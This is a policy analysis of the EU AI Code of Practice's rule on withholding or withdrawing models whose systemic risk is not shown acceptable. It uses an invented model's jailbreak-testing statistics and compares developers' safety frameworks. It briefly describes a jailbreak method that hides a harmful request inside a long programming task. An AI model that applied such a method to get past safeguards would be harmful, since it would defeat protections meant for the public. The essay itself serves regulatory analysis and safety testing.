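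Missing evidence also counts against the model in other parts of the Code. A signatory must explain in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable, which a company with inconclusive evidence could not do. A signatory that can't find a qualified outside evaluator must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The Code's recital on the precautionary principle supports a cautious reading of Measure 4.2 but adds no rule of its own. In it, Signatories recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks where the scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", which describes the open result well. The recital states only one specific consequence, that companies should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks, and it does not mention acceptance. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on the wording of the measure.

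Three objections remain. One is that the Code's measure on monitoring after release refers to risks that could be "determined to not be acceptable", which sounds like a positive finding of danger. This is weak evidence against the stricter reading. If anything, it suggests that the different word order used for the decision to proceed was deliberate.

Another objection is that precaution has limits. The legal article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's notion of acceptable residual risk with precaution, but also with proportionality and the idea from safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company could therefore argue that once it has done all reasonably practicable testing, it may accept the remaining doubt. This argument has some merit, because no amount of testing removes all doubt. But it bears on which criteria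 a company should write into its Framework. Once P has committed itself to a limit of 1 in 1,000, it can't treat the limit as met because of the cost of further tests.

The most important objection is that a company could determine that a risk is acceptable on little evidence, because the Code does not state how confident a signatory must be. P could count no failures in a handful of tests, put the failure rate at zero and determine that the risk is acceptable, leaving no open result on paper. However, the Code requires a safety margin that allows for the limitations of the assessment, and it requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous. Its glossary mentions large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as ways of showing that rigour. A company that ignored the uncertainty in its own tests would therefore be departing from the Code, though the AI Office might have to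 argue about how much uncertainty is too much.

### How many clean tests model M would need

In the invented example, P's testers make 1,000 attempts to get past M's safeguards, and all of them fail. This does not prove that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed.

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If M's true rate were at P's limit of 0.1%, a clean run of 1,000 tests, in which every attempt fails, would still happen about 37% of the time. At twice the limit it would happen about 14% of the time. Statisticians often set the upper bound on the true rate at the value that gives a clean run a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 puts this bound very close to 3/*n*. For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, three times P's limit. To bring it down to 0.1%, P needs about 3,000 clean tests.

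Applying the same 5% standard in the other direction, to ask when P has shown that the limit is exceeded, gives all three results:

| Tests | Within the limit | Open | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No result is enough | 0 to 3 successful attacks | 4 or more |
| 3,000 | 0 successful attacks | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |

The open result is common, even for a model whose true rate is within P's limit. If M's true rate were 0.05%, half of what P allows, about 78% of runs of 3,000 tests would include at least one successful attack. P could then run a larger series, and with exactly one success it would need about 4,750 tests in total. But it should fix the number beforehand, because a company that keeps testing until it passes has more chances to pass by luck. If P also halved its limit to 0.05% as a safety margin, it would need about 6,000 clean tests.

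A few thousand automated tests are affordable for a company of P's size. The difficulty is in the assumptions behind the formula.

The first is that the tests are independent. Suppose P's 3,000 tests consist of 300 attack methods with ten rewordings of each. If the rewordings of a method nearly always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 tests are about as informative as 300, and the upper bound is 1%, ten times P's limit.

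The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real attacks. Real attackers search for weaknesses, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. The success rate can then jump from almost zero to almost certain for anyone who knows it. Ziosi and colleagues report a public competition in which participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and they conclude that adversarial testing regularly misses failures before release. The 95% bound accounts only for chance variation among attacks like those P tried, not for attacks that nobody at P thought of.

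P's criterion is reassuring only if P also notices and blocks people who keep trying, because at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. P would have to explain this when it justifies its criterion. For biological risks, METR's example instead requires that thousands of hours of expert testing find no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards. This measure is closer to how attackers work, but it is harder to turn into a probability and still depends on the testers' skill.

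### Outside evaluators

A company's own testers are likely to share its blind spots, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Appendix 3.5 of the Code therefore requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk as well. These evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in their management. The Code goes further here than Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to carry out and document adversarial testing but not to use outside evaluators (Future of Life Institute's annotated copy).

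A provider may do without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. In the second case, the provider must count the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty.

The provider still makes the decision after external evaluators supply their evidence. P could proceed against its evaluators' advice, but its Model Report would have to describe whether and how their input had informed the decision and include their available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. After release, a suitable number of external evaluators get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the provider can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.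 In a case like M's, external evaluators would probably help most by finding new methods of attack, since P's own 3,000 tests can't cover attacks its staff never thought of.

### The Model Report and the safety case

P must explain its reasoning to the AI Office in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe how P decided to proceed. It must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For M, one such condition might be the publication of a jailbreak that works on similar models. If such a condition occurs, P must update the report.

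This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in various industries have long used safety cases. In both documents, the developer has to argue that the system is safe, not just report that the tests found no problem. Listing the conditions also requires the author to say what would prove the argument wrong, as a good safety case does.

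But a Model Report can be much looser than a full safety case. A safety case for M would start from a claim such as "M does not significantly help anyone carry out a large-scale cyberattack" and divide it into parts. P would have to show that the safeguards stop nearly all harmful requests, that the tests resemble real attacks, that P detects and bans persistent attackers, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards. Evidence would support each part, and a reviewer could see which one was weakest. Measure 7.2 doesn't require this structure. A safety case also usually concerns a specific setting, whereas a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products. The Code doesn't require an independent reviewer to accept the argument before release. In METR's example, the company writes a safety case before internally using a model that could speed up AI research, and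 both a governance board and an outside organisation must approve it.

Requiring full safety cases might not improve matters much. Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether a method designed for mature technologies suits one that changes as quickly as AI. A safety case is less valuable when the risks are numerous or hard to define, and it can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so a polished argument may create false confidence. The looser justification in a Model Report has the same problems, but a safety case at least makes its assumptions easier to find. In M's case, the justification depends almost entirely on the assumption that the testers attacked as well as real criminals would.

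### Similarly safe or safer models

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a provider may compare its model with a "safe reference model" instead of making a full demonstration of this kind. The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk. M is probably more capable at hacking than P's earlier models, which would rule out this route for cyber offence, but it might qualify for harmful manipulation.

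A new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different scenario for harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, ignoring a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the provider knows of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. The provider must also allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in these comparisons.

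If the model qualifies for a given risk, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report or make the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models. This makes sense for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, because a full assessment would mostly repeat earlier work.

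The rules for reference models are the weak point. A model qualifies as a reference if it has been through the full assessment, its provider has determined that the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. But it also qualifies if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore qualify on inconclusive evidence, without anyone having shown that it is safe, even though Measure 4.2 treats inconclusive evidence as a reason not to accept the risks. The practical effect is limited, because the frontier models of late 2026 generally score well above those of early 2025 and cannot use them as references. But a weaker model could still enter the market based on a comparison with one that no provider ever assessed under the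 Code.

Comparisons can also form a chain. Suppose P fully assesses model A, releases B because it is similar to A, and later releases C because it is similar to B. B can serve as a reference only if P's reduced assessment of it counts as a full one, which the wording leaves open to argument. If it does, small differences can accumulate. Ten steps that each raised a capability score by 2% would leave the last model about 22% above the first, although no single comparison showed a material change. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem of this kind, in which the industry judges new models against shifting baselines and absolute risk grows unnoticed. P could avoid it by comparing every new model with A.

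A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a serious incident gives the provider reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are not acceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it or to complete all the parts of their assessments that were skipped. The Code doesn't expressly require the provider to take the dependent models off the market in the meantime.

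Six months is a long time if the flaw found in A probably exists in B too. The deadline is better read as covering only the missing assessment work. Measure 4.2 continues to apply to B, so if the incident means that P can no longer determine B's risks to be acceptable, P has to act without waiting for the six months to end.

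## What a provider must do when risk is not found acceptable

If a signatory cannot determine that a model's risks are acceptable, Measure 4.2 of the Code requires it to hold the model back, make it safer and assess it again (Future of Life Institute's copy).

Measure 4.2 has two paragraphs. Under the first, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The second applies when they have not. They must then take appropriate measures to make the risks acceptable before proceeding, and in particular they must:

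1. keep the model off the market, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
2. add safety measures, such as better filters, or security measures against theft;
3. identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance determination.

A company that wants to go ahead with the model has to take all three steps. Adding a filter isn't enough, because the company has to test the filter to know whether it works. The list, on a literal reading, also rules out repeating the tests on an unchanged model, even if the first results were inconclusive. A company could argue that the steps don't apply yet because it is still gathering evidence for its first determination, which seems reasonable as long as the model stays off the market.

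The duty can also start while the risks are still considered acceptable, because signatories must act when risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". Suppose a model's risks are found acceptable today, but its developer plans to connect it next month to a tool that will make it much better at hacking. The developer can see that the risks would then no longer be found acceptable, so it has to prepare stronger safeguards or postpone the tool. It probably doesn't have to withdraw the model in the meantime, since withdrawal is required only "as necessary".

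The Code doesn't define "soon", but two other provisions give a rough idea of how far ahead signatories have to look. A company's Model Report must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and its periodic Framework review must consider how it expects to develop and supply its models over the next 12 months. A company would find it hard to claim that it hadn't foreseen a change described in its own Model Report.

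### Model M fails before release

In the invented example, Provider P tries 3,000 times to get past model M's safeguards before release and succeeds twice. The observed rate of 0.07% is below P's limit of 0.1%. But by the 5% standard used earlier, the true rate could be as high as 0.21%. P can't show that M is within the limit, so it is not allowed to release M.

P finds that both successful attacks hid a harmful request inside a long programming task. It trains M to recognise such requests, adds a filter to M's outputs and starts another round. Under Measure 1.2, P doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so it can probably keep its scenarios for a cyberattack. It can't keep the 3,000 test results, because it has since changed the safeguards they tested. P also needs to test new kinds of attack, since M may only have learned to refuse the two that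 worked.

The Code sets no limit on the number of rounds, so a model that has not improved could eventually pass by luck. Suppose P's changes achieve nothing and M's true rate stays at exactly 0.1%, which just fails P's criterion. Each round of 3,000 tests then has about a 5% chance of producing no successful attacks. The chance that at least one round produces none is more than one in five over five rounds and about 40% over ten. If P planned for up to ten rounds, it could keep the total chance of passing by luck at 5% by requiring about 5,300 tests with no successful attacks in each round. The Code requires rigorous evaluations and a safety margin, which should cover this problem, but it has no express provision on repeated attempts.

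The AI Office may not learn of M's failure while P is holding M back, because the Model Report is due only when a signatory puts a model on the market. If M eventually passes, the report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding M's risks, which ought to include those from the failed rounds. P must also keep a record of its key decisions and give it to the AI Office on request.

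### New evidence against model M after release

In another version of the invented example, M passes and P releases it. Three months later, an outside evaluator tells P about a new jailbreak. P tries it 1,000 times and succeeds 20 times. That 2% rate is twenty times P's limit.

P receives the evaluator's finding through the post-release monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires. The finding undermines the justification in M's Model Report, so Measure 7.6 requires P to update the report and repeat the full assessment. P must also review its Framework under Measure 1.3, because M's safeguards have become materially less effective. In the review, P must assess whether the Framework's procedures are still appropriate and whether it has followed them. If P finds a risk that it will depart from the Framework in future, it must plan how to prevent this.

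None of these measures sets a deadline for P to restrict or withdraw M. P has to complete the updated report "within a reasonable amount of time". Until then, it could argue that its original determination still stands and that it may keep selling M as before.

The early trigger is the best answer to that argument. After seeing 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, P can foresee that M will fail the next determination. P must therefore act under Measure 4.2 at once, for example by blocking the new jailbreak or suspending M's hacking abilities for most customers. If neither works, P must withdraw M while it looks for a better safeguard.

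P can install an emergency filter before it finishes the whole assessment. Measure 7.6 requires a company to complete the assessment first when it is updating the report because of a deliberate change to the model. Here P is updating the report because of the jailbreak, and the filter is a response to it. Requiring P to finish the assessment first would leave customers with the weaker safeguards for longer.

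Reporting deadlines are shorter if somebody has already used M to cause harm. If P learns that M was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send the AI Office an initial report within five days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code sets no fixed date by which P must stop supplying M, even after such an incident.

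### Deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report

The Code's deadlines mostly concern documents:

| Document | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Approve it | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Framework | Give the AI Office the full text, including later versions | Within five business days of approval |
| Framework | Review it | Every 12 months after release, or earlier if there are reasonable grounds for doubt |
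| Model Report | Give it to the AI Office | By the time of release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Model Report | Update it after new evidence | Within a reasonable time |
| Model Report | Update it because of a deliberate change to the model | Before the change reaches the market |
| Model Report | Update it for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
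| Model Report | Give the AI Office an updated version | Within five business days of approval |

A signatory may use the 15-business-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must also send an interim report without delay. That report must include all the reasons for proceeding that the full report would give, and describe any material change the model makes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that others could copy. P could therefore postpone the detailed test results and descriptions of safeguards, but not the decision itself.

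The delay of fifteen business days also applies to updates. For those three weeks, customers may already be using the model while the AI Office has the company's reasoning but little of the evidence. The Code doesn't explain how the AI Office decides whether a company is acting in good faith.

The five-day periods also start only when the company approves a document under its own procedures, so a slow approval delays them. The first version of a Framework has a fixed deadline for approval, but updated versions do not. A Model Report that needs updating after new evidence has no fixed deadline either, although an unreasonable delay would breach the duty to update it in reasonable time.

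### What the wording leaves open

The words "as necessary" let a signatory choose between withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, but not choose a measure that fails to make the risk acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and signatories recognise that they should interpret the whole chapter with that purpose in mind. So P could not respond to a 2% failure rate by adding a line to M's terms of use that criminals would ignore. If two measures would both work, P may choose the cheaper one.

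It is less clear whether development must stop. The rule in the first paragraph covers development, but the list of steps mentions only measures affecting the market. Stopping all development would make the second step impossible, since training a model to refuse harmful requests is development. The sensible reading is that P may continue work that reduces M's risk but may not continue training that improves M's hacking ability.

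It is also unclear when the duty to stop development begins. A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but during training it only has to run lighter tests at points it chooses, and extend the assessment if those tests give it reason to. A model may therefore be in training for months before anyone formally determines whether its risks are acceptable. If the first paragraph required a determination before all development, nobody could train a new model. In practice, the duty probably starts when the lighter tests show that the model would fail the full assessment, or make this foreseeable.

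P might want to supply M to 50 vetted security companies, which could use it to find flaws before criminals do, while the public version is still failing its tests. Measure 5.1 lists access for vetted users as an example of a safety measure, and Measure 4.2 includes restricting supply among the responses to a failed determination. One could infer that P may serve the 50 companies while it works on the public version.

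But supplying a model to 50 commercial customers is still making it available on the market, and the first paragraph allows this only after a successful determination. The better reading is that P must make a separate determination for the restricted version, which the Code's definition of a model allows. P may well be able to show that the risk is acceptable with 50 known customers, whose use it can monitor closely. P's Framework would need a suitable criterion, since a limit on how often anonymous attackers get past the safeguards doesn't address whether a trusted customer might leak its access. The case for letting restricted supply continue during a reassessment is stronger for a model already on sale, because restriction is then a step towards reducing an existing risk.

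The Code does not require P to delete M. P may store M indefinitely, but it must protect M's parameters against theft until it securely deletes them or makes them available for download. Keeping M is useful if P later finds a safeguard that works, though a stored model that is too dangerous to release remains a target for thieves and for P's own staff.

### How the rule changed during drafting

Experts wrote three drafts of the Code before the final text, and the duty not to proceed changed in each. The European Commission published the first for comment on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Under it, each company would write its own conditions for not proceeding with a model, and for removing an existing model from use or deleting it. After a stop, the company could continue by introducing better safeguards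 or "through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". It could thus have released a model because the expected benefits outweighed a risk that remained high.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) removed the cost-benefit route. A company that had stopped would have to add safeguards and then show that the risk was below an unacceptable level. The draft still encouraged companies to consider a model's potential benefits when justifying a release. It also introduced a process for taking a model out of service and falling back on another, except for openly released models.

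The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had softer wording. Companies would compare their findings with their criteria "to inform the decision" whether to proceed. If a model already on the market posed unacceptable risk, they could restrict, withdraw or recall it, or "otherwise address the systemic risks", which could have covered almost any measure.

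| Version | What allows a company to go on after a stop | Treatment of models already released |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis | Remove or delete them under the company's own conditions |
| December 2024 | Better safeguards, then a demonstration that the risk is below an unacceptable level | Take them out of service if needed, unless openly released |
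| March 2025 | Steps to make the risk acceptable, then a new determination | Restrict, withdraw, recall or otherwise address the risk |
| July 2025 (final) | Better safeguards, then a new determination that the risk is acceptable | Restrict, withdraw or recall them, as necessary |

The final rule is firmer than the third draft's because the company's determination of whether risk is acceptable now settles what it must do. The final rule also covers a company with inconclusive results. The third draft did not, because it had one measure for risk that the company "deemed acceptable" and another for risk that it "deemed unacceptable". This change supports the stricter reading of inconclusive evidence, though the experts may have made it for other reasons.

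The final text also dropped some useful detail from the third draft, which required companies to watch during training for changes in risk that would "warrant pausing development" and to have safeguards ready before a model reached a tier that needed them. Companies also had to describe in their Frameworks how they would stop developing or supplying a model. The final text has the early trigger but no such instructions, which is partly why it is unclear what stopping development means.

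The exception for openly released models also disappeared, although providers still cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A provider can fully control the risk of such a model only through the determination it makes before release.

### If no provider can show acceptable risk

The discussion so far has assumed that only one company fails to show that its model's risk is acceptable. All the leading developers might fail together if their models gained a dangerous ability that nobody knew how to safeguard, or if one jailbreak worked on all of their models. The experts had considered that safeguards might not exist. The third draft gave an example risk tier for models that could fully automate cyberattacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. A company would need very strong protection against theft before its model reached that tier, and the experts noted that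 such protection did not yet exist.

Measure 4.2 of the Code binds each signatory separately with respect to its own model. The Code does not provide for a joint pause or let the AI Office declare one. If one company cannot show that its model's risk is acceptable, other signatories do not have to stop or even reassess unless this gives them grounds to doubt their own models. In the recitals, signatories recognise the value of sharing evaluation methods, but not of coordinating releases. Signatories that agreed to hold back their products might also have to consider EU competition law.

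The Code has no waiver for public benefit either. A company could argue that M would help hospitals repair their software, but once M fails under P's criteria, that argument can't justify releasing it. Small companies may write shorter Model Reports, but they follow the same rule on when they may proceed.

There is also no exception for competition. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, P still has to determine that M's own risks are acceptable. P can't normally use the rival's model as a safe reference model, because it would need detailed knowledge of that model, including its parameters. The Code makes one allowance for what others have released. Its security rules don't require a signatory to protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already available for download.

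A company can still take benefits and competition into account in its own criteria. P might argue that M adds little risk because attackers already have similar tools, or define acceptable risk partly by comparison with rival models. It would then have to justify in its Framework how such a criterion ensures acceptable risk, which is difficult if all the compared models are dangerous. Companies can also rewrite their Frameworks, and several have reserved the right to do so in response to competitors.

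Measure 4.2 has no general exemption for models already on sale. If a shared jailbreak defeated everyone's safeguards, each signatory would have to restrict or withdraw the models that depended on them. Older and weaker models that never needed those safeguards could stay on sale, so customers would lose the most capable models but not all AI services. The Code sets no common date, so signatories might act at different speeds. The first to withdraw a model could lose customers to those that had not yet acted.

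On one reading, these requirements amount to a general halt. If none of the signatories to the safety chapter, which appear to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could determine that the risks of a model above a certain level were acceptable, none could supply it, use it or continue to make it more capable. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable, however long that takes. The halt would last until somebody found adequate safeguards, even though no authority had ordered it.

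The other reading is based on the companies making separate decisions under different criteria. One company may accept evidence that another finds insufficient, and the experts made this more likely when they dropped the second draft's aim of comparable risk tiers across signatories. The third draft explained that a common scale contradicted the flexibility companies had been given to define their own tiers. Signatories may also leave the Code. Meta never joined, and in a statement reproduced by Mondaq, it objected that the Code contains measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta did not single out Measure 4.2, but that measure's promise not to proceed is an obvious candidate if Article 55 contains no such duty. Developers outside the Code could therefore continue unless the Act itself stopped them.

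The first reading correctly describes what the signatories have promised. If each of them honestly found that it could not show the risk to be acceptable, the promise would stop them all from releasing models at that level. The second reading is probably the better prediction. A company that expected to be unable to release a model for a year while its rivals earned money would have strong reasons to loosen its criteria or leave the Code, and the Code would not prevent either.

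## What developers' own frameworks say about stopping

Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the promise to proceed only when risk is acceptable can be strict at one company and lax at another. Outsiders can't fully check how strict a company's criteria are, because a signatory gives the AI Office its whole Framework but has to publish at most a summary. Several companies also have voluntary safety policies, some older than the Code, and these may differ from what they have promised the AI Office.

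### Which document applies in the EU

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its Framework under the Code and also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, it said that its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4 of 8 July), separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework that covers its legal duties. Anthropic published the framework in December 2025 to comply with the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". These presumably include the AI Act, since Anthropic (2026) lists all four of the Code's specified risks among those the framework covers. Anthropic's descriptions of the framework mention tiers, safeguards,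 protection against theft and incident response, but no rule on stopping. The voluntary policy therefore shows how Anthropic thinks about stopping, but not what it has promised the AI Office.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, closely follows the Code's vocabulary, down to a section headed "Risk Acceptance Determination".

Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published policies. All three are among the twelve companies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the 2026 revisions. Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, is not included. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates xAI's policy to 20 August 2025. It compares eight developers with the Code's measures but gives documents for only five.

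The quality of these policies varies a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on four aspects of risk management. On governance, the median company scored 20%, and combining the best score any company got on each criterion gave 75%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how companies work out how dangerous their models are, the same method gave only 39%. One explanation in the study is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be under development.

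### What must be in place before release

The documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ most in how firmly they rule out a release.

| | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | Tier 3, for example a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | A model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation |
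| Needed before release | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, with safety margins | Safeguards that do the same, plus a safety case at critical levels | For chemical and biological weapons, at least the current protections |
| Rule on holding back | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Release only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable | A delay in two competitive situations; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" |
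| Who decides | Not named; the board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust |
| Rivals' models | No clause | Count when the company judges whether risk is acceptable | Determine whether the promise to delay applies |

Google DeepMind's rule on release is the closest to Measure 4.2. It allows external release "only after" the responsible body determines that the remaining risk is acceptable, so an inconclusive assessment should keep a model off the market. The rule is narrower than the Code's because, for misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires this judgement of its safeguards only before external release, while Measure 4.2 also covers further development.

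OpenAI says it will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that it may release one if the risk falls within them. Neither statement covers a model whose risk OpenAI cannot determine, though the natural reading is that OpenAI must find the risk acceptable before release.

OpenAI is more cautious when evidence about capability is missing. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. METR reports that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all did this for biological risk and added the corresponding safeguards. Under this approach, a company can't avoid the duty to add safeguards by running weak tests, though whether the safeguards work remains a separate question.

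Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, and all three companies are vague on this point. Google DeepMind's critical level for cyber offence is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two competent evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached that level. The company also uses alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches that level, but doesn't publish the scores that trigger them. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

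The frameworks match the Code least well on harmful manipulation. The Code requires a tier for this risk, and Google DeepMind has one, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI's public summary has a heading for the risk but no tiers under it, and OpenAI doesn't list it among the risks whose probability and severity it currently estimates. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but Measure 4.1 contains no exception on that ground. If the full version that OpenAI gave the AI Office has no tier either, OpenAI is departing from the Code on this point.

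Google DeepMind may have a similar problem with biological and chemical weapons, for which it defines only one critical level. Once it concludes that a model has reached that level, the Code will require it to add a higher one.

The Code also requires a Framework to describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Only Anthropic names the officers who make the final decision. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk, but the public summary does not expressly give the board a veto over a release. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it makes such decisions.

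### Whether a promise to consider pausing is enough

Unlike the other two policies, Anthropic's has two columns for each threshold, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for its recommendations to the whole industry. Under the demanding conditions in the second column, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

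Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the highest in the policy. They also don't cover what seems the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In every case they don't cover, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer.

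A Framework that commits a company only to consider pausing would not satisfy Measure 4.2 of the Code. The company could decide against pausing and still have kept its word, but Measure 4.2 does not allow that choice when a signatory cannot determine that a model's risks are acceptable.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is weaker than the Code, but that alone does not put the company in breach. Anthropic states in the policy that it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go further. As a signatory of the Code, it has promised to follow Measure 4.2 whatever the policy allows.

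The policy could still cause Anthropic difficulties with the AI Office. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It has promised to acknowledge significant risks there "in absolute terms", even where its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, and it then explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic conceded in such a report that a model posed a high risk of catastrophe, but justified releasing it by the benefits, it would also have to explain to the AI Office, in the Model Report, why the model's systemic risks were acceptable. The Code's first draft would have let it point to the benefits, but the experts removed that option.

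Google DeepMind's framework uses some of the same reasoning. A model's protection against theft can count as adequate if the company judges that the benefits of releasing its parameters openly outweigh the risks. Under the Code, that judgement alone couldn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards, or release a model it would otherwise hold back, if a rival has released something similar. Whether such a clause is compatible with the Code depends on what the company uses the comparison for.

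Measure 4.1 allows a company to consider how much harm a release would add, if it can justify using that criterion. For example, criminals gain little from a new model if they can already download an equally capable one without safeguards.

Google DeepMind's clause mostly fits this description. When the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

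Every company can reason this way about the others. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies release comparable models one after another, and that each model independently gives some criminal group a 10% chance of a successful attack. The first release raises the chance of at least one successful attack by 10 percentage points and the fifth raises it by only about 6.6, but after all five the chance is 41%. If the companies set their limits by what each release adds, nobody is responsible for the total.

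The comparison also requires information that companies rarely have. A developer can test how easy a rival's public model is to jailbreak, but it can't see how closely the rival monitors its customers or how fast it bans them.

OpenAI's clause is harder to defend. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model it judged a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". A rival's release might be a reason to reassess a risk that OpenAI has already judged critical, but it can't by itself make that risk acceptable. As an exception to a company's criteria, the clause conflicts with Measure 4.2.

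OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision brought "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, found its structure more sensible than the old one's. But it objected that OpenAI generally did not specify what level of assurance its safeguards had to reach, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

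OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 does not contain the competitor clause. In it, OpenAI states without exceptions that it will not release a model whose remaining risk is too high. This should be the governing rule for models in the EU. But OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices, so it would help if the company stated explicitly that the competitor clause doesn't apply to releases covered by the Code.

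Anthropic promises to delay only if its competitors lag behind or are careful. A well-functioning Code could in theory help to show that they are careful, because each competitor that had signed would have had to justify its models' risks to the AI Office. But those justifications are largely confidential, and the published summaries might not amount to the "strong evidence" Anthropic asks for. It would have no comparable information about companies that had not signed.

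### How a company may change its criteria

A signatory may change its Framework at any time without getting outside approval first. Measure 1.3, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires it to explain the change in a dated changelog and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A company could therefore approve looser criteria on a Monday, release a model under them on Tuesday and send the new Framework the following Monday. The AI Office might learn of the change sooner from the Model Report, which is due at release unless the company qualifies for the 15-day delay.

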